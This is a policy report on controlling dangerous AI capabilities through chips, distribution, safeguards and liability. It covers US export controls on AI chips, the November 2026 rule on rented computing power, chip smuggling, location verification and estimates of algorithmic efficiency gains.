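# Regulatory targets for controlling dangerous AI capabilities: hardware, distribution, software limits and liability

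## Four places to put a control, and what happens as barriers fall

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or help people do, some things that governments want to stop certain people from doing. The usual example is designing a dangerous pathogen, but others include breaking into computer networks and making fake nude pictures of real people. A rule can rarely act on such a restricted capability directly, because the capability is only a pattern of behaviour in software. Rules therefore usually act on one of four main targets connected to it: hardware (the chips developers need to build the system), distribution (the channels through which users get it), software limits (the restrictions its makers program into it) and liability (the legal responsibility of the people involved when it does harm).

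The differences between the four places depend on how developers make and release AI models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After training, the developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests to it (a hosted model), or publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify (an open-weight model). The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account, but nobody can do these things to a copy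 on someone else's computer.

### The four targets

A hardware control acts on the equipment that someone needs to produce or run a capability. The obvious AI example is an export licence. A company such as Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, may not ship certain products to certain countries without government approval. Sellers must comply, and there are few of them. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from a legal research institute, explains why chips are suited to this kind of control. A chip that one laboratory is using at full capacity is unavailable to any other. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and the biggest data centres are visible from satellites. A single firm, ASML, supplies all the machines that the leading factories use to print the finest circuits. The drawback is that a ban that keeps chips from a country's weapons programme also keeps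 them from its medical researchers.

Distribution controls target how a finished capability reaches users. A law can require app stores to take down an app that undresses people in photographs, whoever wrote the app and wherever they live. A government can also tell the provider of a hosted model which customers to turn away, or place requirements on other intermediaries such as cloud hosts, model repositories and payment processors. LawAI regards such platforms as the last big chokepoint before harm happens, with the caveat that the major ones process billions of transactions, so even a low error rate affects millions.

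A software limit lets people have the system but blocks some of its abilities. A rule might require a chatbot's developer to train the model to refuse requests for instructions on growing a pathogen, or to run a filter on the server that catches such requests. These measures are called safeguards, and the developer must build them. Their weakness is that anyone who has the weights can change the finished model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which is a short course of further training that costs little.

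Liability applies after harm has occurred. In one case that LawAI cites, a mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide and alleged that the product's design was defective. Liability of this kind does not require anyone to obtain a licence or install a filter beforehand. The court decides who is responsible, perhaps the developer, the company that built the app, or the user, and the hope is that the prospect of paying makes all of them careful in advance.

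LawAI distinguishes seven stages between the chip and the harm: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, app companies, enabling platforms and end users. Google alone occupies four of them. The four-part division used here is coarser, but it sorts rules by what a government has to control, which is what changes when the technology gets cheaper.

### Three ways a barrier falls

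All of these controls depend on a barrier, meaning the money, skill, equipment or access someone needs to produce or use the capability. Barriers can fall in different ways, and a control that still works after one kind of fall may not work after another.

The most familiar way barriers fall is that training gets cheaper. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to two causes. The first is better hardware, as the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. The second is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Language models have also become cheaper to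 train. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

A barrier can also disappear within hours when someone releases or steals a finished model. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and everyone who downloaded them got a model that few of them could have paid to train. A thief who copies weights from a developer's servers also gets a finished model. Distillation is slower and copies only part of a model's capability, but it lets a developer gain that part cheaply by training its own model on a stronger model's answers.

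Running a model takes far less computation than training it, but a large model still needs more memory than an ordinary computer has. Engineers reduce the memory needed by storing each weight in fewer bits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, calculated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that a model of about 40 billion parameters would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs under $2,500. That assumes roughly half a byte per weight and leaves room for working memory. Paying someone else to run a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. The skill barrier falls once somebody packages the model in an easy-to-use app.

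A chip licence mainly affects the cost of training models and, to some extent, of running them at scale. It does very little about a file already on the internet. This is why it matters so much how a particular capability spreads.

### Cheaper training also helps the largest spenders

It would be natural to conclude that falling costs simply level the field. Pilz and colleagues argue that they do not, using a model simple enough to state in two lines. Let *i* be the money that a developer spends on training, *b* the number of operations it gets for that money, and *p* the performance of the finished model. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

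*b* = *H*(*i*) and *p* = *A*(*b*), so that *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)),

where *H* stands for the price performance of hardware and *A* for the efficiency of algorithms. Both functions improve with time. If one plots performance against investment, therefore, the whole curve moves up and to the left as the years pass. Read horizontally, the shift means that a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it; this is the access effect. Read vertically, it means that a fixed sum of money buys higher performance, which is the performance effect. They are two descriptions of one movement, and no efficiency gain can deliver the access effect alone unless something else holds the leaders back.

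Three actors might want a capability X that appears once a model passes a certain level of performance: a frontier laboratory, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model that has X. Efficiency gains then make this possible for only the laboratory, later for the company, and eventually for the individual. By then, the same gains have taken the laboratory well beyond X, possibly to a new dangerous capability that nobody else has seen. On this account, dangerous capabilities first appear at a handful of large firms and then spread. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch those firms closely and to use the time before a capability spreads.

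Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the simple version makes three false assumptions: that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of new methods at the same time, and that people only use models they have trained themselves. Leaders have raised their spending, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Leading firms have also stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes widen the gap between leaders and followers. The use of models trained by others narrows it, because a single release or theft of weights takes X directly from the laboratory to the individual.

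A further exception, which seems more troubling for policy, is that some capabilities never took much compute to develop. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues note that similar biological tools could help develop weapons. Oversight of the biggest spenders would miss tools like these from the start.

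### Absolute capability and relative lead

The performance effect gives leaders an advantage, but that advantage offers limited protection against dangers that depend on an absolute level of capability. A model that can help an amateur make a toxic agent can do so however much better the frontier model has become, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor would easily find cures for agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. In such cases the access effect determines the danger, and a control on production can only delay it.

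Other dangers depend on who is ahead. In algorithmic trading, a small speed advantage is worth a great deal until a competitor becomes faster, and then it is worth nothing. Military competition between states is somewhat similar, and much of the case for chip export licences rests on that similarity. In these cases a control can stay useful even as everyone's models improve, as long as it makes the rival's improve more slowly. If a country reaches last year's frontier, a policy meant to deny it an absolute capability has failed, but a policy meant to preserve a lead may not have.

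Computer security is harder to place. In principle it favours whoever has the better model, since a defender with a stronger system can find and repair flaws before attackers with weaker systems find them. But repairs take time to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them. The defenders had found the flaws first, but an attacker needed only enough absolute capability to read a fix and act before users installed it. A lead in model capability therefore protects users only once the resulting fixes reach them.

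A lead also shrinks near a performance ceiling, where further improvement makes no practical difference. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now brings no meaningful advantage. Fake photographs may be nearing a ceiling too, because an image that already fools everybody can hardly become more convincing. Near a ceiling, followers do catch up, and leaders can at best defend by running more copies of their models. Where the capability also favours the attacker, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to act before it spreads.

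### How fast the barriers are falling

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. The best-known comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates their finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, commonly rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

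*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, includes a more direct check that compares the compute of older models with that of newer models of matching capability. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median around 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few pairs to compare.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end of the estimates. For each level of capability on a widely used index, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. It measures catch-up by how fast this minimum compute falls, and a weighted average across capability levels comes to 60-fold a year. The weights are subjective, and some individual levels give 16- to 26-fold. One commenter on the post judged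 60 an overestimate but thought 3 too low, because studies of pretraining leave out distillation and the later stages of training.

Two models in Epoch AI's data illustrate why catch-up looks so fast. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Less than six months after GPT-5, it achieved a score within the margin of error using about an eleventh of the compute. The example is limited evidence, because Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative and OpenAI was hardly trying to minimize compute.

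Some estimates are much lower. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. The table shows how long, under each estimate, the compute needed to train a model of the same capability would take to fall a hundredfold. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP becomes less effective at the same pace.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
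|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | about 10 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | nearly 5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Later models that match earlier ones | 10-fold (median) | 2 years |
| MIRI | Least compute yet used to reach a given capability | 60-fold | about 14 months |

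Even the middle of this range may overstate the benefit to people with little compute. Gundlach is also a co-author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes most of the past gains to the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that underlies today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. These changes help more at larger scales. The rate that Ho and colleagues found compounds to some 20,000-fold over a decade, but for someone training with only 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than hardware delivered over the same period. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, algorithmic improvements would have looked much smaller if compute budgets had not grown. If so, the access effect is weaker for an individual who trains from scratch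 than the headline rates imply.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho himself still reads the evidence as pointing to a several-fold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, though he grants that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. He also suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. The catch-up rate probably matters most to a regulator, because followers can use better data and distil from stronger models. That rate is very likely above 3-fold a year and probably below 60-fold, so a policy that works only near one end of the range is risky.

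The lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one is easier to observe. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. For models that fit on one gaming card, Epoch AI found lags of 6 to 12 months in August 2025, and its list of work on open models shows no later update. That calculation somewhat favours the small models, because it allows only enough memory for short exchanges, and long chains of reasoning need more.

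One objection to these figures is that developers can train on public benchmark questions, or very similar ones, intentionally or not. If makers of open models do this more than makers of closed models, the benchmarks understate how far behind open models are. Epoch AI concedes the point for small models, which it thinks are more likely to have been tuned to particular tests. Its own figures are consistent with the objection, showing a lag of about seven months on two exams with fixed questions but over twelve months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

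Other assessments also give longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months on cyber tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months for a later Moonshot model and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. These assessments cover different models and skills, so none is a clean test of the objection, but they suggest treating four months as the low end. Even eight months is short compared with the time legislation can take. Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024, and LawAI reports that its provisions will not apply until June 2026 at the earliest.

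### Four questions to ask of any control

A control is easier to enforce when fewer parties must comply. A regulator can supervise a handful of chip designers, which are large enough to have reputations and compliance departments, but not everyone who owns a gaming computer. The number of parties also affects whether partial compliance achieves anything. LawAI points out that where entry is cheap, rules that bind only the established firms may just move the activity to less scrupulous ones.

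A control is harder to maintain when people can copy or replace the thing it restricts. Two laboratories cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, but anyone who has a file of model weights can copy it without loss. Replacement is slower than copying and easier to overlook. Buyers who cannot get a restricted chip have a reason to pay for a domestic one or to look for methods that need fewer chips. LawAI mentions the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a possible result of this pressure.

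Some breaches are easier to detect than others. A customs officer can inspect a shipment, but nobody observes a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home until the results appear somewhere, and perhaps not even then. Detection matters more than the size of the penalty, because the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment.

When a control fails, the victim usually bears the loss at first and must find a defendant and go to court to recover it. Lawyers would like to shift the loss to the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but they will often disagree about which party that was when a developer, an app company and a user are all involved. A defendant may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court would award, and so have little reason to fear a lawsuit. A large developer can pay for many kinds of harm,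 though perhaps not for a catastrophe. An anonymous person with a downloaded model generally cannot, and the victim may never learn who it was.

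## Export licences for AI chips

AI chips and the machines used to make them come from very few companies, so a government that can direct these companies controls most of the world's chip supply. Nvidia and its usual alternative, AMD, are American designers that don't own the factories that make their chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces the vast majority of Nvidia's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. TSMC buys its machines from a few suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

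The United States can control exports of AI chips partly because the companies that design them are American. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia may therefore need a US export licence, even if it never passes through the United States.

### How a licence works

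The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licences, and its Export Administration Regulations list the products that need one. For AI chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). A TPP of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has a high performance density, meaning a lot of processing power for its area.

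The exporter must then ask where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If the answers mean the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will probably refuse the licence; under a presumption of approval, it will probably grant it; and under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the list of controlled chips. A later sale to another country, or to another user in the same country, can need its own licence.

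### From shipments to rented computing power

BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that could help modernise China's military. The test for chips partly depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a powerful chip with slower links could fall outside it. A year later BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Since 17 November 2023 the requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered as well as where it is located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a sale to a Chinese company's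 foreign branch needs a licence wherever the branch is.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It introduced a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS (2026) eased the policy for China. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the exporter met certain conditions. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

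All of these rules left some doubt about whether they covered renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one, and many apparently did. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, as operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

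BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. The simpler of its two main parts requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

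The other part covers data centres anywhere abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million units of TPP. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company with a parent in one of these places counts as being from there, even if it is based elsewhere.

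"Knows" has a broad meaning here. If a data centre will not or cannot identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the duty also extends to indirect customers, such as a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one. If a data centre operator starts serving Chinese customers above the limit with chips it already owns, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Computing that only ranks or recommends products and content is exempt if it is reported to BIS.

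### What 12 million units allow

The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This matches the TPP of 16,000 given above, since 12,000,000 divided by 16,000 is 750. Because the limit applies to computing power, a customer reaches it with fewer chips when using newer, faster ones.

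How large a model could a company train on 750 H100s? Each performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. In practice a training run uses perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips stand idle while data moves between them. Over 90 days the total is

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Three months at the limit would provide roughly a ninth of that. The table extends the calculation to some other models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute (the GPT-5 figure is speculative) and a round figure of 10^26 FLOP for a current frontier run.

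| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 2 years |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | about 7 years |
| Frontier run | 10^26 | over 10 years |

A company that stays below the limit therefore cannot train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. It could train something like Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models at the start of 2026, in just over six months. Because methods improve, the same 750 chips can train a better model each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a ninefold shortfall disappears in two years. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so a competent team could probably now train an equally capable model within the 90 days.

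The limit leaves room for activities that need far less compute than pretraining, such as fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a stronger one, or running a model for many users. It applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so it does not cap a company's total rentals worldwide. BIS counts sites as linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, which would probably cover one large training run across several buildings but not many separate small jobs. The rule does not affect chips that Chinese firms design and make for themselves without depending on American technology. It does not forbid rentals above the limit, because BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS will be open to granting licences, though BIS has not said what factors it will consider.

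The limit looks strict for data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low, since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power under its licence exemption for small orders. Suppliers must now check who owns their customers' customers, and a single medium-sized Chinese client can trigger the duty.

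The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for everything in the rule. BIS also says that part of the restriction is not new. The 2023 rule covers exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now reads this to include a data centre where a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing power. It says that companies that broke the rule on this reading should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements contestable, and many operators in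 Southeast Asia will have reason to challenge them.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Chip smuggling certainly happens, but its scale is unclear. In 2025 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* collected the main public evidence. A *Financial Times* investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China through Southeast Asian ports over three months. The *New York Times* reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went on to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Erich Grunewald, who studies smuggling at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described shipments of between a handful and 10,000 chips. The chips usually passed through a company in a third country that had imported them legally.

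For comparison, Nvidia's legal sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region were $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. The $1 billion is therefore large enough to matter, but it covers one period and is not an annual rate. Investigators find the shipments that leave traces, so a total based on known cases is probably too low. The surge in Southeast Asian imports includes chips that stayed in local data centres for rental to Chinese customers, and trade statistics do not separate these from any chips moved to China.

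The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, suggests that enforcement can be slow even when the suspect is large. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of customers it would not supply, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The government acted publicly only on 23 November 2026, when BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by BIS's regulations, and applications face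 a presumption of denial.

BIS's stated ground for listing the seven was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) stresses. BIS did not claim that any of them had diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Chinese technology group Alibaba also denies wrongdoing on behalf of its listed subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and says it will challenge the decision, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. The listing is therefore evidence of official suspicion and does not increase the count of smuggled chips.

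The listing's likely effect was also disputed. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, objected that BIS had left out the footnote it usually adds to extend such bans to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have almost no effect. BIS rejected this reading. Tom's Hardware also wrote that the listing should work for advanced processors, because a separate worldwide rule already puts them under BIS's authority wherever they are made. If that is right, the omission affects only less advanced chips.

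### Licences without deliveries

The H200 policy shows that chips licensed for export may not be delivered. Licensing records released by a congressional committee chair in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

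If each of those chips were about as fast as an H100, together they would provide more than 1,100 times the computing power that the November rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. In the same year, the government was willing to let Chinese firms own that much computing power while it prepared to restrict much smaller rentals. The rentals could include Blackwell chips, which the government would not let companies sell to China. This partly explains the difference, but the limit also counts H200s. American policy on chips for China changed direction several times between 2022 and 2026, which makes it hard to judge what a consistent control would have achieved.

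### Whether the controls slowed rivals

Supporters of the controls can point to how hard Chinese companies work to get around them. Smuggling is expensive and risky, and few buyers would bother if an equally good chip were on sale at home. Chinese AI companies were also trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the new rule arrived, according to a Reuters report of 12 November 2026 cited by The Tech Portal, so they evidently considered computing power a constraint. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, told Transformer in 2025 that Blackwell chips were "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically".

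The eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with this account but does not prove it. American laboratories had a lead before the controls began and spend more money, so Chinese models might have lagged anyway. They might also have caught up by now if they had had free access to chips. No one can observe what would have happened without the controls, and enough chips got past the controls that the actual history is a weak test of their effect.

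The opposing argument is that the controls gave China a reason to build its own supply. Chinese developers that cannot buy from Nvidia buy instead from Huawei or Cambricon, two Chinese designers of AI chips, which helps fund those companies' next designs. Transformer cited reports in 2025 that China aimed to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Developers who are short of chips may also find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek perhaps did. Anyone can adopt such methods once they are public, so chip controls could lower the compute barrier for everyone.

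This argument has weaknesses too. Tripling production is still only a plan, and a small output may remain small even after tripling. The Chinese government also wanted a domestic chip industry before October 2022, so not all of the industry's growth can be attributed to the controls. Chinese substitutes also depend on the same scarce machines. If ASML and Tokyo Electron are barred from selling their best equipment to Chinese factories, more demand for Chinese chips does not by itself create the capacity to make them. The US government has also tried to limit that demand. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" its regulations.

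Both effects can be real, since a shortage of chips slows a developer this year and helps fund a competitor to Nvidia over the next ten. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. People who expect the most dangerous or militarily decisive systems within a few years will accept faster substitution later in exchange for a lead now, while those who expect the contest to last for decades will worry more about losing the Chinese market. The H200 policy was an attempt to compromise by letting Chinese firms keep buying American chips, but not the best ones. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes President Trump defending the idea on the day BIS released the rental rule: "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing." The compromise has hardly been tested, because there were no deliveries by May and a halt afterwards.

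The evidence suggests that export controls made top chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. The controls did not keep any particular level of capability out of China for long, and Chinese firms now publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so the controls are mainly useful for preserving a lead over Chinese developers.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS has few inspectors for a trade that crosses many borders, and chips are hard to trace once they leave port. One proposed remedy is to use the chip to verify its own approximate location. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because the signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

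The verifier sets up a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. The landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives after *t* milliseconds comes from a chip at a distance *d* of at most

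*d* = 300 km × *t* / 2.

Dividing by two accounts for the journey there and back. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. The chip is actually nearer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and the equipment takes time to respond.

A fast answer from a chip rules out a distant location, but a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The time limit depends on how far the landmark is from the place being ruled out. A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 km of it, which excludes mainland China. Bangkok is only about 830 km from the nearest part of the Chinese province of Yunnan, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within about 5.5 milliseconds. Using several landmarks around a data centre narrows the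 area further.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and its cost seems low. According to Transformer, the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. IAPS estimates that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration used Google's existing cloud servers, so the actual figure could be lower.

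The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such a mechanism in exported advanced chips. The original bill did not prescribe a method and gave the industry 180 days to comply. Trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review first. Others objected that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. By one IAPS estimate, the work could take as little as six months.

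A more serious objection is that foreign buyers may not trust the chips. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the tracking proposals appeared, and other foreign buyers might also prefer chips that Washington cannot track. If enough of them turned to Huawei, the United States would lose both sales and the ability to track anything. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches" for disabling them remotely, and argued that both are bad ideas. A kill switch is a stronger mechanism than location verification, but it is also more dangerous, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down a customer's data centre. Measuring a delay requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and it reveals only the chip's approximate location, not the data being processed.

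Location verification also cannot detect remote use. A chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing rents would pass the check because it is where it should be. Location verification addresses smuggling, while the November rule on rentals depends on checking who the customers are. Curbing one route would probably send more business to the other.

Nvidia has softened its position on chip tracking somewhat. It had belonged to an industry group that described tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the software can track where processors are for US government audits.

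### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

By early December 2026, three chip bills were close to becoming law. Congressional leaders wanted to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. The White House could still ask for changes, and a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

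One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Another, the Match Act, covers chipmaking machines. It would have American officials negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign suppliers. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the later version would require them to get American permission.

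The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft with a permanent one. The bill would also restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If Congress passes that part, the government will have a firmer legal basis for limiting chip rentals than BIS's reading of its existing powers.

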